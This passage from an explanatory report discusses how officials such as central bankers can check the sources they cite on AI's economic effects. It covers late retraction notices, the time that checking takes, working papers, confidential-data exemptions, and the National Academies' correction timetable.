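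Editors' notices on doubtful papers may achieve little if they come late. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes research on a group of doubtful medical trials that received notices an average of five years after publication. The notices made little measurable difference to citations, which usually peaked about four to five years after publication with or without a notice. This suggests that a warning is far more useful in the first months, when officials are choosing their sources, than years later. It doesn't show that notices are useless, because larger studies have found that citations fall after retraction.

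### What checking costs

A speechwriter who is short of time can do the deletion test first, check the status of every source, and save the other steps for the studies the argument needs. A central banker's speech may have thirty footnotes, and an hour on each would take most of a working week, but few of those sources support a conclusion. Barr's footnote would have needed only a quick status check. Lagarde's prediction depended on three studies, so full checks would have taken perhaps half a day, plus the wait for replies.

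None of these steps requires a paper to be published in a journal, so officials can follow them without waiting for peer review. Waiting could leave them relying on evidence about tools nobody uses any more. A recent working paper whose data several people have seen can be better evidence about current AI than a published article on GPT-3.5, as long as whoever cites it calls it a working paper.

Economics journals often exempt confidential records from their rules on sharing data. Requiring all data to be public would end some of the best workplace studies, but the exemption covers the kind of study that outsiders find hardest to check. Even when the data are public, a program that reproduces every table confirms only that the tables match the data file, and the people in that file could still be invented.

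A journal or university could instead ask the company to confirm that it supplied the data, and have someone other than the author inspect the records under the same secrecy agreement. The company would stay anonymous to readers. This would take staff, and some companies would refuse, but the paper could then disclose the refusal. Data rules give editors some power, as the retraction of the survey on AI and confidence showed.

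Universities would also have to change how they handle doubts about unpublished work. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* recommends that journals assess a concern within four weeks, either publish a notice or be deciding the case by 12 weeks, and resolve most cases within 25 weeks. It also recommends judging whether a paper is reliable separately from whether anyone committed misconduct. If MIT had followed this timetable from Elkan's email of 5 January, an interim notice would have been due by 30 March, three days after the congressional briefing but two days before Lagarde spoke. If the timetable had started in early February, when the disciplinary committee took the case, the notice would have been due after both events.

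These targets are ambitious, given that retractions typically come about 2.4 years after publication, according to 文 (2026) in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* ("National Academies urge journals to correct errors faster"). Journals rarely disclose when they first heard of a problem, so nobody knows how much of that time they spend handling complaints. COPE's guidelines ask for a prompt response but set no deadlines. C. K. Gunsalus, a specialist in research ethics, called the proposed timetable sensible and useful, but warned that some of the other recommendations repeat norms that are hard to enforce.

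Central banks and research services control their own websites, so they can add a dated note to a speech or briefing as soon as they learn that one of its sources is unreliable, without waiting for universities or journals to agree.
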